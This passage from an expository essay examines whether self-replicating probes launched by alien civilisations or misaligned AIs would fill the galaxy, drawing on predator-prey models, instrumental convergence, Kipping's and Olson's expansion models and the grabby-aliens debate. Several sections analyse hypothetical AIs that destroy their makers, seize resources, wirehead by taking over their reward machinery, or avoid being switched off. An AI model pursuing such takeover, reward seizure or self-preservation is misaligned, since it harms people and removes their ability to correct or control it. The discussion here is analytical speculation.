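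But Forgan's predators starve when they run out of other probes, and Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, argue that this is unrealistic because a probe that mutates into a predator would probably keep its ability to mine. When they added this ability to the equations, the predators drove the original probes to extinction and then multiplied about as fast as the originals would have without them, so the galaxy would still fill with probes.

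Chen and colleagues found an exception for predators that can eat only other probes. The number of these predators either rises and falls in cycles or, if they also break down easily, settles at a fixed level. An attempt to make probes safer might accidentally produce such predators. Engineers might program a probe to stop gathering resources if it no longer recognised its relatives as its own kind. This would link recognition to feeding, so a single mutation could disrupt both and leave a predator that feeds only on the original probes.

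Predators would also have trouble catching the expansion front. Wiley points out that the leading probes move outwards at full speed and stop only to copy themselves, and that predators have to make the same stops. A predator that appears on the eastern side of the front cannot catch probes heading west. It could keep ordinary probes from reaching the stars beyond it, leaving what Wiley calls a predator shadow. Only predators arising independently on all sides could enclose the lineage, which would take a high mutation rate. If the predators can mine, they can fill the shadow themselves.

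### Lotka's law and the odds of survival

Alfred Lotka, one of the two people who developed the predator-prey equations, also studied how many papers scientists publish. In 1926 he found that the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². About 60 per cent of authors have one paper, 15 per cent two and 0.6 per cent ten.

Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, applies this pattern to survival. Lotka's law seems to fit many series of trials with only two outcomes, such as winning or losing a golf tournament. A species facing an asteroid impact or a nuclear war also either survives or doesn't, so Peacock expects the number that survive *n* such threats to fall as a power of *n*. He thinks the same would probably apply to probes. They might multiply exponentially at first, but a long series of dangers would make spreading almost as hard for them as for living things.

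Trials with two outcomes do not produce Lotka's law by themselves. If every species had a 50% chance of surviving each threat, about one in a thousand would survive ten, and the share would halve with each further threat, falling faster than any power law. A power law can arise if some species are sturdier than others. For example, if their chances of surviving a threat are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one in eleven survives ten threats, and the survivors are mostly the sturdy ones.

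Copying makes a bigger difference, because an asteroid can wipe out a species confined to one planet but can destroy only the probes at one star, and their relatives elsewhere can replace them. Peacock accepts that a species spread widely through space would probably have a better chance of lasting, and says his argument does not rule out a successful lineage of probes. The comparison with living things is also less discouraging than it sounds, since life on Earth has kept copying itself for more than three billion years even though individual organisms die and most species go extinct.

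Accurate copying preserves the first probe's faults along with its goal. Having many probes does not protect a lineage against a fault they all share, just as carrying spares does not protect a single crossing against a design fault in the spares themselves. For example, a component might always fail after 5,000 years, or the design might need an element that is scarce in much of the galaxy. Life gets past such obstacles partly because its copies vary. Probes that never varied would have to recognise the problem and redesign themselves, and that ability would make it harder to keep their goal fixed.

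## Whether a civilisation or a misaligned AI would launch a probe

The single-probe argument assumes that some of the AIs that displaced their makers would launch a probe able to fill the galaxy. Astronomers debated a similar assumption about living aliens long before anyone applied it to AI. According to *Social science perspective on the Fermi paradox*, more than half of the several dozen known explanations of the silence depend on how alien civilisations behave.

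### The case for refusing

Sagan and Newman replied to Tipler that any species intelligent enough to build self-replicating probes would realise how dangerous they were and refuse. They calculated that if the number of probes kept growing exponentially, the descendants of a single one could turn the galaxy's entire mass into copies within two million years, as Bertolami (2010) reports in *Cosmological thinking*. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* says they considered building such machines suicidal. Sagan and Newman also thought that civilisations would destroy any replicators others had built.

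The two-million-year figure is too low. The galaxy's stars weigh very roughly 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> kilograms, which a single thousand-tonne probe would reach after about 117 doublings, or one every 17,000 years over two million years. But the doubling would stop long before that, and the probes would have to average 0.05*c*, including stops, just to cross the galaxy in that time. Most of the mass is also hydrogen and helium, which are poor materials for machines. Still, a disaster that took ten times as long would hardly reassure a prudent civilisation.

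The physicist Gregory Benford (not the Benford who worked on Starshot) had made much the same case a year earlier, in a letter printed alongside Ornstein's article in *Physics Today*. He wrote that cosmic rays would alter the machines, and that the machines might compete with their makers for raw materials or come home to destroy them. He guessed that cautious builders would keep their probes within a few hundred parsecs of home, and that the galaxy might contain thousands of these regions without much overlap. But a region 300 parsecs in radius is nearly 2,000 light-years across. A thousand of them would cover more than a third of the galactic disc, so the Earth could easily be inside one.

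Other correspondents in the same issue doubted that anyone would fund a probe. The radio astronomer Frank Drake objected to Tipler's "readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". He estimated that a probe moving at 0.1*c* would need at least 10<sup>22</sup> joules, which he equated with a century of American energy production, and thought a civilisation would rather use the energy to turn its polar regions into gardens. Michael Gerver, who worked on fusion, pointed out how hard it was to raise $30 billion for projects that would produce results in ten or twenty years. He could believe that the chance of any species spending that much on a project that would take 10,000 years to produce results was below one in ten billion.

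Tipler replied that the price would fall. He estimated that a probe travelling at 0.1*c* would cost 10<sup>14</sup> dollars, mostly for fuel, but the price of raw materials relative to wages had been falling for two centuries. If that trend continued for four more centuries, the probe would cost 10<sup>11</sup> dollars, half the American defence budget of 1982. A civilisation spread across its solar system would also have a much larger budget.

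A civilisation that refused to build replicators might still spread by other means. Eric Jones and Barham Smith of Los Alamos thought it silly to leave the galaxy to machines when the same technology could carry human genes. They expected human migrants to fill the galaxy within a hundred million years.

### One exception is enough

Hart objected that explanations of this kind must hold for every civilisation at all times. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, gave the name "monocultural fallacy" to forgetting this. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) credits David Brin with a similar idea, the principle of non-exclusiveness, which holds that alien species will not all behave alike. According to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), even if 99 per cent of civilisations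 annihilated themselves, that would do little to resolve the paradox.

The fallacy is easy to commit because many of these explanations are plausible for any one civilisation. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that exponential growth cannot last and that surviving civilisations therefore grow too slowly to have reached us. Centauri Dreams describes work by Kopparapu and his co-authors, who found that a population far larger than ours could live well on much less energy than its planet receives as sunlight, and so might not feel compelled to fill the galaxy. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig disputes the assumption that an intelligent species will spread as far as it can, according to Astronomy's *Why we aren’t alone in the universe*.

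All three may be right about most civilisations, but a civilisation that doesn't need more room may have other reasons to launch probes. Universe Today lists several that the physicist Gregory Matloff has considered: leaving a record before dying out, watching or attacking neighbouring civilisations, and planting simple life in lifeless oceans.

The more civilisations there have been, the rarer launching would have to be for us to expect no probes here. Wiley estimates the number of probes that should have reached our solar system by multiplying the number of societies that have ever existed, counting colonies, by the share that launch, the number of missions each one starts and the share of the galaxy each mission reaches. His lowest figures are 100,000 societies and one mission each, reaching 1 per cent of the galaxy. With these figures, the expected number of probes here is below one only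 if fewer than one society in a thousand launched. With his highest figures, ten billion societies and ten missions each that reach the whole galaxy, it would have to be fewer than one in a hundred billion. Wiley assumed that at least one in ten would launch.

Several explanations together might account for the silent sky even if none could alone. If three independent obstacles each stopped 99 per cent of civilisations, only one in a million would get past them all. Ellery, in *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, attributes this approach to Dobler, who suggests that different explanations might apply to different kinds of civilisation. Ellery objects that the combination must keep accounting for every civilisation even as the mix of civilisations changes, and he thinks only something stable, such as the impracticality of interstellar travel, could do that.

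Sagan and Newman's idea that civilisations would destroy each other's replicators partly avoids the fallacy, since some could launch as long as others stopped them. A reader commenting on the Centauri Dreams article imagines a peaceful civilisation that finds somebody's harmless probe, expects it to mutate into a killer eventually, and sends out hunters to destroy all such probes and whoever built them. The hunters are carefully designed to mutate slowly. But they would have the same trouble catching an expansion front as predator probes would, and the first civilisation in its part of the galaxy would have no neighbours to stop it.

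### What an AI would gain by launching

The runaway replication that deters a prudent civilisation may be exactly what a misaligned AI is trying to achieve. One of Wiley's scenarios for the start of a runaway lineage was a malevolent civilisation releasing it on purpose. He set this aside because neither Tipler nor Sagan and Newman had it in mind. A paperclip maximiser comes close to that scenario, though it has no malice, and for such an AI the two-million-year estimate would be a reason to launch.

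The argument also applies to AIs with goals other than making paperclips. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help it achieve the final ones. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems needs computers, one that makes paperclips needs metal, and one that preserves a statue needs ways to protect it. All three can use more energy and matter, and all three fail if somebody switches them off. Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* makes the same claim about alien civilisations, that they would seek to preserve themselves and acquire resources whatever their ultimate goals.

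A launch requires three further conditions. The civilisation's or AI's goal must be open-ended, so that achieving more of it is always better. Resources at another star must be useful for that goal. And the launch must use fewer resources than it brings in.

The last condition is the easiest to meet. The Sun radiates Drake's 10<sup>22</sup> joules in 26 millionths of a second, though that may be a century of output for a large country. An AI collecting only a millionth of the Sun's light could supply it in 26 seconds. The AI would have to power only a few launches, and Benford's doubt that living things would plan thousands of years ahead would not apply to it.

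Instrumental convergence describes what would follow if an AI consistently pursued an open-ended goal and cared about results far away. It doesn't show that AIs usually turn out like that.

### Goals with limits

An AI's goal can be bounded in amount, such as making at least a million paperclips. The AI can make and count them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. Bostrom pointed out that an AI that tries to maximise its chance of success will therefore always have some use for more resources, for instance to count again. But once it has made and counted the paperclips, launching probes would bring only a minute benefit, and even a slight risk that they would come back and damage the paperclips could outweigh it. An AI built to stop once it was 99 per cent sure of success would have no reason to launch any.

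An AI might instead care only about what happens on one planet. It would then place no value on paperclips around another star, though it might still want outposts to warn it of attack, or a plan for the death of its own star. A few outposts would not fill the galaxy. But if the AI wanted to hold every star from which an attack might come, it would also have to guard each new outpost against the stars around it, and it could end up expanding much as an AI that wanted paperclips everywhere would.

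Short-sightedness would have to be fairly severe to stop an AI from launching a probe. Consider an AI that sends a 500-tonne replicator at 0.1*c* to a star like the Sun, 10 light-years away. The launch takes about 7.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules, before losses in the launcher. If building takes 500 years, the AI's machines begin to use the star's full output 600 years after launch, and each year of that output is about 16 trillion times the energy spent on the launch. Suppose the AI discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, so that a benefit next year counts for 99 per cent of the same benefit today. The star's future output is still worth about four trillion times the energy spent on the launch. The launch stops being worthwhile only at a discount rate between 5 and 6 per cent. An AI that cared about nothing beyond the next decade, or beyond the end of its current task, would not launch the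 probe.

The last kind of limit comes from how people train AI. Many systems learn from a reward signal, a number that measures how well they are doing. An AI that came to pursue the number itself might seize the machinery that produces it and set it to the maximum, which researchers often call wireheading. It would then have nothing left to gain except more time at the maximum, so it might still have a use for defences. If the number had no maximum, a bigger memory could hold a bigger number, and the AI would again have a use for unlimited matter.

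### Ambitious and unambitious AI

Hanson calls an AI unambitious if its values give it no use for the rest of the universe, and ambitious otherwise. Either kind could destroy the civilisation that built it, but only an ambitious one would go on to make changes visible in the sky. He concludes that people who expect a catastrophe mainly because of the Great Filter should worry much more about unambitious AI than about misaligned AI in general.

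He added that an ambitious AI seems much easier to design than a friendly one, so perhaps designers should make ambition their first priority. It's hard to see how this would help. The silence may be evidence about which kinds of catastrophe have been common, but giving an AI a reason to expand into other galaxies would not make it safer for people nearby.

Explaining the silence with unambitious AI also commits the monocultural fallacy. Nearly every AI that took over a planet would have to be unambitious, even though the species that built them had different brains, histories and reasons for wanting an AI. The limits on their ambition could differ, since one could have a bounded goal and another a steep discount rate. But each would have to stay unambitious for as long as it lasted and prevent anyone else on its planet from building an ambitious rival.

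It would be more believable that misaligned AIs all lacked the ambition to launch probes if this had a common cause. For example, builders everywhere might find it easiest to train AIs on tasks that finish quickly and have checkable results, and the AIs might end up caring only about such results. Nobody knows whether AIs built by different species would resemble one another in this way, and if there had been thousands of them, a mere tendency would not be enough to explain the silent sky.

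### AIs that destroy themselves

An AI might kill its makers while it still depended on them. Chips wear out and power stations need repairs, so an AI without machines to do this work would eventually stop. A good planner would wait until it could run the chip plants itself. This explanation therefore works only if nearly every AI that takes over can destroy a civilisation but badly misjudges what it needs to survive. The makers must also be wiped out or permanently crippled, because a few survivors could rebuild in much less time than probes take to cross the galaxy.

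The blog post *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* considers AIs whose goals are unstable or incoherent. An AI's goal might change whenever the AI examines it, contradict itself, or stop making sense once the AI learns more physics. Most such AIs would crash, but a few might become very powerful through self-improvement without becoming stable, and then destroy both their makers and themselves. The post notes that humans have also gained power through general reasoning despite serious flaws. It argues that AI is a better candidate than nuclear war for a danger common to all civilisations, because almost any advancing civilisation would try to build AI, and being peaceful would not be enough to avoid the danger.

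One commenter replied that an AI could release simple self-replicating probes before it broke down. These would be too rigid to have a crisis about their goals, so they would keep spreading without the AI. Even machines that could not fly to another star might drift from comet to comet and fill the galaxy in about a billion years. The post's defender answered that an unstable AI might acquire dangerous weapons long before it could build a starship, and that any probe intelligent enough to colonise the galaxy might break down in the same way as its parent.

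The two also disagreed about how many AIs the explanation has to cover. The critic said all of them, and the defender said only enough to make the silence unsurprising. The defender is right in principle, but the difference is small. For at least an even chance that none of 100,000 independent AIs had started a visible wave of probes, each could have had at most about a 1 in 144,000 chance of starting one. The defender suggested that unstable AIs of different designs might come to behave similarly as they modified themselves, which would make such a low probability more plausible, but he didn't explain how this would happen.

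### Fear of its own copies

An AI with a stable, ambitious goal might still hesitate to launch probes, for a reason much like Sagan and Newman's. Radio signals would take years to reach its copies, so it could not supervise them. If a copying error or a long period of learning gave one of them a different goal, the original would have created a competitor as capable as itself, with the resources of a whole star.

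An AI that feared its copies might become rivals could still launch probes, and reduce the risk by protecting the copies' goals against errors or keeping the copies within a few light-years. Staying at home is also risky, because someone else might launch, and the AI would then face them with the resources of a single star. Fear of rivals would prevent a launch only if the AI trusted its own copies less than it trusted strangers. AIs would probably weigh these risks differently, and if even a few were confident in their copies, their probes would spread. Fear of rivals can therefore explain the silent sky only if it deters nearly all ambitious AIs.

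### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed that advanced civilisations might be dormant. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. The hypothesis would apply equally to an AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible.

The hypothesis depends on Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so a computer that sheds its waste heat into space needs at least 2.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules to erase a bit. As the universe expands, it will cool towards around 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees above absolute zero. An AI that saved its energy until then could erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits with it.

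Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that this gain is an illusion. Erasing a bit means moving disorder somewhere else, and Sandberg and his co-authors had assumed that it could only go into the cold background of space. But today's universe contains many other things that are far from their maximum disorder and can absorb it. A blank memory, for example, can take up one unwanted bit for each blank bit, whatever the temperature outside. An AI can use these things at any time, and waiting does not increase the number of bits they can absorb.

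Even without that objection, aestivation would not be a reason to stay at home. An AI planning to use the galaxy's matter in the distant future would want to claim it before anyone else did and stop the stars from burning their fuel. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only about 0.7 per cent of its mass as energy, so the loss is small beside a gain of 10<sup>30</sup>, but a maximiser would still have reason to prevent it. The probes would therefore already be here, dormant, and the stars would still be shining only because the AI could not put them out or did not think it worth the effort.

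A single aestivating AI could keep the whole galaxy silent, even if most others would not wait, as long as it spread everywhere first and left guards to stop latecomers from using the galaxy's matter. Those guards would have to be near enough to stop us as well once we began to take apart asteroids or launch our own probes.

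## Probes from other galaxies

If a probe's descendants can fill one galaxy, there is no obvious reason for them to stop at its edge. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe moving at 0.1*c* would take 25 million years to reach it. Some of the slower crossings of our own galaxy would take longer. Tipler suggested in 1980 that most of the universe should be full by now, but Kipping points out that Tipler never published a calculation that allowed for the expansion of the universe.

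Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a trip between galaxies differs from a trip between stars mainly in how long it takes. If a probe's contents can stay inert for the shorter flight, they can probably stay inert for the longer one. A LessWrong page, *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, gives their counts of the galaxies that probes leaving here could reach as 116 million at 0.5*c* and 4.13 billion at 0.99*c*, compared with 762 million at 0.8*c*. What the silence implies depends on how many galaxies could already have sent probes to us, which Armstrong and Sandberg put in the millions. SciTechDaily quotes a comment on their paper that if intelligent life is rare, it must be much rarer than one civilisation per galaxy.

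### How expansion slows a front

Because space is expanding, cosmologists often use comoving distance, which is the distance between two galaxies today. It stays fixed while the real distance grows. The scale factor *a*(*t*) is the size of the universe at time *t* relative to its size now, so *a* is 1 today and was smaller in the past. A front that moves at speed *u* past the galaxies around it covers comoving distance at the rate *u*/*a*(*t*).

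Each year of flight therefore adds less comoving distance than the one before. When the universe was 4.5 billion years old, *a* was about 0.41, and a front at 0.1*c* gained 0.24 light-years of comoving distance a year. Now it gains 0.1, and once distances have doubled it will gain 0.05. A front that set out at 0.1*c* when the universe was 4.5 billion years old would by now have passed galaxies 1.4 billion light-years away. One that sets out today will never get much beyond 1.7 billion light-years, because the expansion is accelerating.

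A coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes, so it reaches fewer of them than it would at a constant speed. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) explain why a front of replicators can avoid this slowdown. They compare the front to an aeroplane, whose engines hold it at a steady speed relative to the air. Probes at the front stop, build new probes from local material and launch them at full speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's counts are for coasting probes. A front that kept up 0.5*c* would eventually reach about seven times their figure of 116 million galaxies.

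### Kipping's model

Kipping's June 2026 preprint uses only three quantities: the spawn rate λ, which is the chance per billion years that a given galaxy launches a spreading front; the front's speed *u*; and the start time, which is the earliest anyone could have launched one. Kipping calls the spread an "infection", meaning any self-propagating change that stops a region from producing observers like us. The change need not be visible from a distance or involve probes.

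To find how much of the universe has filled up, take one galaxy, such as ours, and consider a front launched at some past time. It can have arrived by now only if it started within the comoving distance that a front could cover since then. The sphere of that radius contains a certain number of galaxies, which Kipping works out from a density of one per hundred cubic megaparsecs (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years). Multiplying that number by λ and adding up over all launch times gives the number of fronts that should have arrived. It is proportional to λ, so it can be written *k*λ. The chance that none has arrived is e<sup>−*k*λ</sup>, and the filled share of galaxies is

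*f* = 1 − exp(−*k*λ)

This is the formula (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> from the single-probe argument in another form, with galaxies in place of AIs. Everything except the spawn rate goes into *k*:

*k* = (*t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*<sub>s</sub>) + (4π/3) *n*<sub>G</sub> *u*³ ∫ [∫ d*t*″/*a*(*t*″)]³ d*t*′

Here *t*<sub>0</sub> is the present, *t*<sub>s</sub> is the start time and *n*<sub>G</sub> is the density of galaxies. The inner integral runs from the launch time *t*′ to the present, and the outer one covers every launch time since *t*<sub>s</sub>. The first term is for fronts that begin in the galaxy, and the second is for those that begin outside it. At 0.1*c* the second term is several hundred thousand times larger than the first.

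Kipping bases the start time on the star Kepler-444, which is about 11 billion years old and has five planets smaller than the Earth. Rocky planets therefore existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. Adding the 4.5 billion years that the Earth took to produce a technological species gives 7.3 billion. He prefers an earlier start, at 4.5 billion years, because it would be surprising if Kepler-444 had the first rocky planets and humans were the fastest species to evolve. Taken literally, that start time requires evolution somewhere to have been faster than on Earth, because a planet had to form first.

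The table gives Kipping's launch rates for a half-full universe. The other figures follow from his formula, as does the whole row for 0.01*c*.

| Front speed | Start time after the Big Bang | Average number of galaxies within reach of us | Half full today if this share has ever launched | 99.9% full today if this share has ever launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01*c* | 4.5 billion years | 700 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
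| 0.1*c* | 7.3 billion years | 170,000 | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 0.1*c* | 4.5 billion years | 700,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Close to *c* | 4.5 billion years | 700 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million |

With a hundred billion stars to a galaxy, one launch per million galaxies is one per hundred million billion stars.

The last two columns differ by a factor of ten because the formula is exponential. Rearranging it gives *k*λ = −ln(1 − *f*), which is 0.69 when half the galaxies are full and 6.9 when 99.9 per cent are. A tenth of the half-filling rate leaves 93 per cent of galaxies untouched. The universe thus goes from nearly empty to nearly full as λ rises a hundredfold, and nobody can estimate λ nearly that accurately. Kipping concludes that a half-full universe is a tipping point, and so a poor explanation for why no probe has reached us. However, how much we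 can infer from our own survival depends on how we reason about observers.

Kipping acknowledges that the model is crude. It assumes that probes fill each galaxy instantly, that the next launch follows without delay, and that a launch was as likely nine billion years ago as it is now. The last assumption probably exaggerates the danger, because the earliest fronts have had the most time to spread and civilisations may have been rarer early on. But moving the start time 2.8 billion years later changes the answer only by a factor of about four. A commenter at Centauri Dreams asked whether life on Earth might have come from an infection, in which case a full galaxy could still contain observers.

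### Olson's expanding civilisations

Olson (2014) had already worked out most of this mathematics in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*. He borrowed it from the physics of phase transitions, in which bubbles of a new phase appear at random and grow until they merge, like steam bubbles in boiling water. Olson replaced the bubbles with aggressively expanding civilisations. Kipping describes his own model as a minimal version of Olson's.

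Unlike Kipping, Olson ties the rate at which expanding civilisations appear to the history of star and planet formation, so almost none exist before the universe is 7.5 billion years old. Olson also adds a delay between the arrival of the first probes and any visible change to the matter around them, and assumes that the civilisations burn some of that matter for energy. Enough of these civilisations would very slightly slow the expansion of the universe.

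In Olson's default scenario, the front moves at 0.5*c* and the delay is 100 million years. One expanding civilisation appears every billion years in each volume of 100 cubic gigalight-years (a gigalight-year is a billion light-years), which holds about 29 million galaxies by Kipping's count. Even at this low rate, the universe would be about 88 per cent full today. Olson chose the numbers for convenience and does not present them as likely.

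Olson's argument requires only a few civilisations to expand, and one of the causes he suggests is an accidental AI catastrophe, in which a self-improving AI with a primitive goal "finds no reason to stop at the boundaries of its home world". He also thinks Sagan and Newman's argument that no sensible species would build replicators shows only that nobody would want a probe instructed to copy itself for ever.

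*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) splits the appearance rate into the rate at which civilisations reach our stage and the fraction of those that go on to expand. The absence of fronts limits only the product of the two, so civilisations like ours could be common if hardly any expand, or very rare if most do.

Olson's model also shows how a nearly full universe could look empty. Suppose the front moves at 0.94*c*, and visible changes begin 800 million years after the first probes arrive. The universe would now be 98.8 per cent full, but observers in only 2.5 per cent of the remaining space could see any sign of the probes. In the rest of that space, the probes would arrive before the light from their work. Even with no delay, fast fronts give little warning. If one set out at 0.9*c* from a billion light-years away, and space were not expanding,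 its light would reach us about 110 million years before the probes. At 0.1*c*, the warning would last nine billion years.

*Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) lists the model's main weaknesses. The model treats matter as evenly spread, which is true only over very large distances. It also uses one average appearance rate for the whole universe and assumes that all expanding civilisations behave alike.

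### Grabby aliens

Hanson and colleagues call civilisations "grabby" if they expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they take over, keep those regions until another grabby civilisation displaces them, and prevent newcomers like us from arising there. Their model has three parameters, which they try to estimate from evidence.

The first is a power, *n*, that describes how the chance of producing a grabby civilisation grows with time. It comes from the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. A hard step is a necessary stage in evolution that would typically take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If life must complete *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time *T* is proportional to *T*<sup>*n*</sup>. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since the 1950s for cells that need several rare mutations to become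 cancerous.

On the few planets where every hard step succeeds, the steps are evenly spaced on average, however much they differ in difficulty. The time left at the end averages the same as the gap between steps, so it can be used to estimate the number of steps. The Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years in all, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Dividing 5.4 by 1.1 gives 4.9 gaps, or 3.9 steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, and using that gap instead gives 12.5 steps. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value for the power in their model, with a range from 3 to 12.

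With a power of 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. Most stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so most civilisations should appear in the very distant future, on planets around these longer-lived stars. Humans therefore look remarkably early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that grabby civilisations will soon have taken all the space, so any civilisation that finds the universe empty must appear before then.

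The second parameter sets how often grabby civilisations appear. To estimate it, Hanson and colleagues treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin, which they argue is reasonable even if humans never expand. The third parameter is the speed of expansion. If grabby civilisations expanded slowly, we would probably see some of their territories as regions that look larger in the sky than the full moon. We don't, which counts strongly against speeds below about a third of the speed of light, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

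They estimate that grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually hold between a hundred thousand and thirty million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. The first figure follows largely from the assumption that today's date is a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin. In the model, space is typically a third to a half full at that point, so the assumption puts us in a universe about that full. Kipping's model uses half only as a convenient threshold.

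The model also covers civilisations that never become grabby. If only one in ten thousand civilisations becomes grabby, we should expect roughly one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. If each lasts a million years, we should expect another to exist there now only if fewer than one in ten million becomes grabby. Someone who believes that many AIs have taken over planets in the Milky Way without expanding further must therefore also believe that such expansion is extremely rare.

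### The dispute over hard steps

In 2021 Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred. Mills, Macalady and colleagues have since challenged it in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), proposing that there may have been no hard steps.

Carter started from the coincidence that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's life, although the pace of evolution seems unrelated to how long a star burns. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, it should have appeared here much sooner. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, then on the few planets where it does evolve, it will tend to appear late, as it did on Earth. Mills and colleagues reject the assumption that the two timescales are unrelated. The early Earth may have been unfit for complex cells or animals, partly because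 its air contained so little oxygen. Their evolution would then have been delayed until the planet changed, and each step could have been fairly easy once conditions allowed it.

The main evidence that a step was hard is that it seems to have happened only once. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues give other reasons why such events might look unique. The first lineage to succeed may fill the available space and crowd out later attempts. It may also destroy the conditions it arose in, as photosynthesis did by filling the air with oxygen. Or the step may have happened several times, but all the lineages except one died out. Their example is an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, which acquired a photosynthetic structure from bacteria about a hundred million years ago. Biologists had widely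 thought this happened only once, more than a billion years ago, in the ancestors of plants and algae. The amoeba's lineage has only three known species, and if it had died out in the distant past, we would probably never have known it existed.

Mills and colleagues grant that the candidate steps are spaced about as evenly as the hard-steps model predicts, and they don't claim to have refuted it. But a serious alternative to the model weakens the case for grabby aliens. With few or no hard steps, the power *n* could be low. If planets around small, long-lived stars are also poor places for life, humans are not surprisingly early, and no deadline is needed to explain their timing. Kipping avoids the dispute by not specifying what determines λ.

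If Mills and colleagues are right, however, the silence becomes harder to explain. Species like ours would be more common than the hard-steps model allows, so a silent sky would mean that a smaller fraction of them had expanded. Mills and colleagues write that the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model, but this is true only of an early filter made of hard steps, not of a late filter.

### What the other galaxies add

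For the single-probe argument, including other galaxies greatly increases the number of chances for somebody to have launched. Suppose an average of one misaligned AI per galaxy has taken over since launches became possible. If we consider only the Milky Way, a one in ten chance that each AI sends out probes would easily explain the silence. If probe fronts cross between galaxies at 0.1*c*, probes from about 700,000 galaxies could have reached us, and even a one in 100,000 chance for each AI would leave only about one galaxy in a thousand untouched. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that it also no longer helps much to suppose that life is common elsewhere and our galaxy is unlucky.

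The argument now depends far more on speed. Probes travelling at 30 kilometres per second were fast enough for the argument within one galaxy, but they could not leave it. Escaping the Milky Way from the Sun's position takes about 550 kilometres per second, and the Sun's motion supplies less than half. Because *k* grows with the cube of *u*, a front moving at 0.01*c* adds only 700 other galaxies, and one at 0.001*c* adds fewer than one.

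Probes also have to last longer. At 0.1*c*, a hop of 10 light-years within the galaxy takes a century, while the flight from Andromeda takes 25 million years, with only thin gas along the way for repairs. Armstrong and Sandberg's doubts about dust also apply here. Copying has to work on a larger scale too, since 700,000 galaxies contain about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> stars. An undetected change of goal that happens once in 10<sup>15</sup> copies would probably never happen while probes filled one galaxy, but it would happen about 70 times across all 700,000. To explain the silence, the change would still have to stop the probes from spreading.

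Sending probes to another galaxy also takes a stronger motive. An AI that discounted the future by up to 5 per cent a year could still think it worthwhile to send a probe to a nearby star. For a probe travelling to Andromeda at 0.1*c*, the limit is about 0.0003 per cent a year, even if the AI would gain the output of a hundred billion Suns. A paperclip maximiser that doesn't discount at all would still send one. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) defines its expanding civilisations as those that seek control of as many resources as possible as a means to other goals, which fits such an AI well. But an AI could want to fill the Milky Way and have no interest in leaving it.

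As before, including more galaxies weakens only those explanations for the silence that vary from case to case. If no machine can keep working through a 25-million-year trip between galaxies, the silence is evidence only about the Milky Way.

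## What probes would leave to be seen, and how far anyone has looked

The sixth premise of the single-probe argument is that we would notice if probes had filled the galaxy. Whether we would depends on what the probes do after they arrive. Converters, such as a paperclip maximiser's probes, would use all the matter they could reach. Explorers might take enough rock and fuel for a few copies and leave the rest alone. Hiders would try to escape notice, perhaps because their makers wanted them to watch for rivals. Astronomers have good evidence against converters, but not much against explorers or hiders.

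### Converters in the solar system

The Earth and the asteroids are still here, so no converter can have been working in the solar system for long. Suppose a thousand-tonne machine lands in the asteroid belt and its total mass, copies included, doubles every 500 years. The belt weighs about 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> kilograms, so the machines would use it up after 51 doublings, or about 26,000 years. Eleven more doublings would bring them to the mass of the Earth. Energy would not slow them much, because pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes only as much energy as the Sun emits in about eight days.

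If such a machine had arrived at a random time in the solar system's 4.5 billion years, the chance that it would not have finished by now is about 1 in 140,000. The mix of large and small asteroids also looks natural, and Ellery cites work in which collisions have kept it nearly steady for about four billion years. If a converter had consumed the Earth, nobody would be here to record it. That limits what anyone can infer from the Earth's survival about converters elsewhere, but it doesn't weaken the case that none has been here.

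### Waste heat

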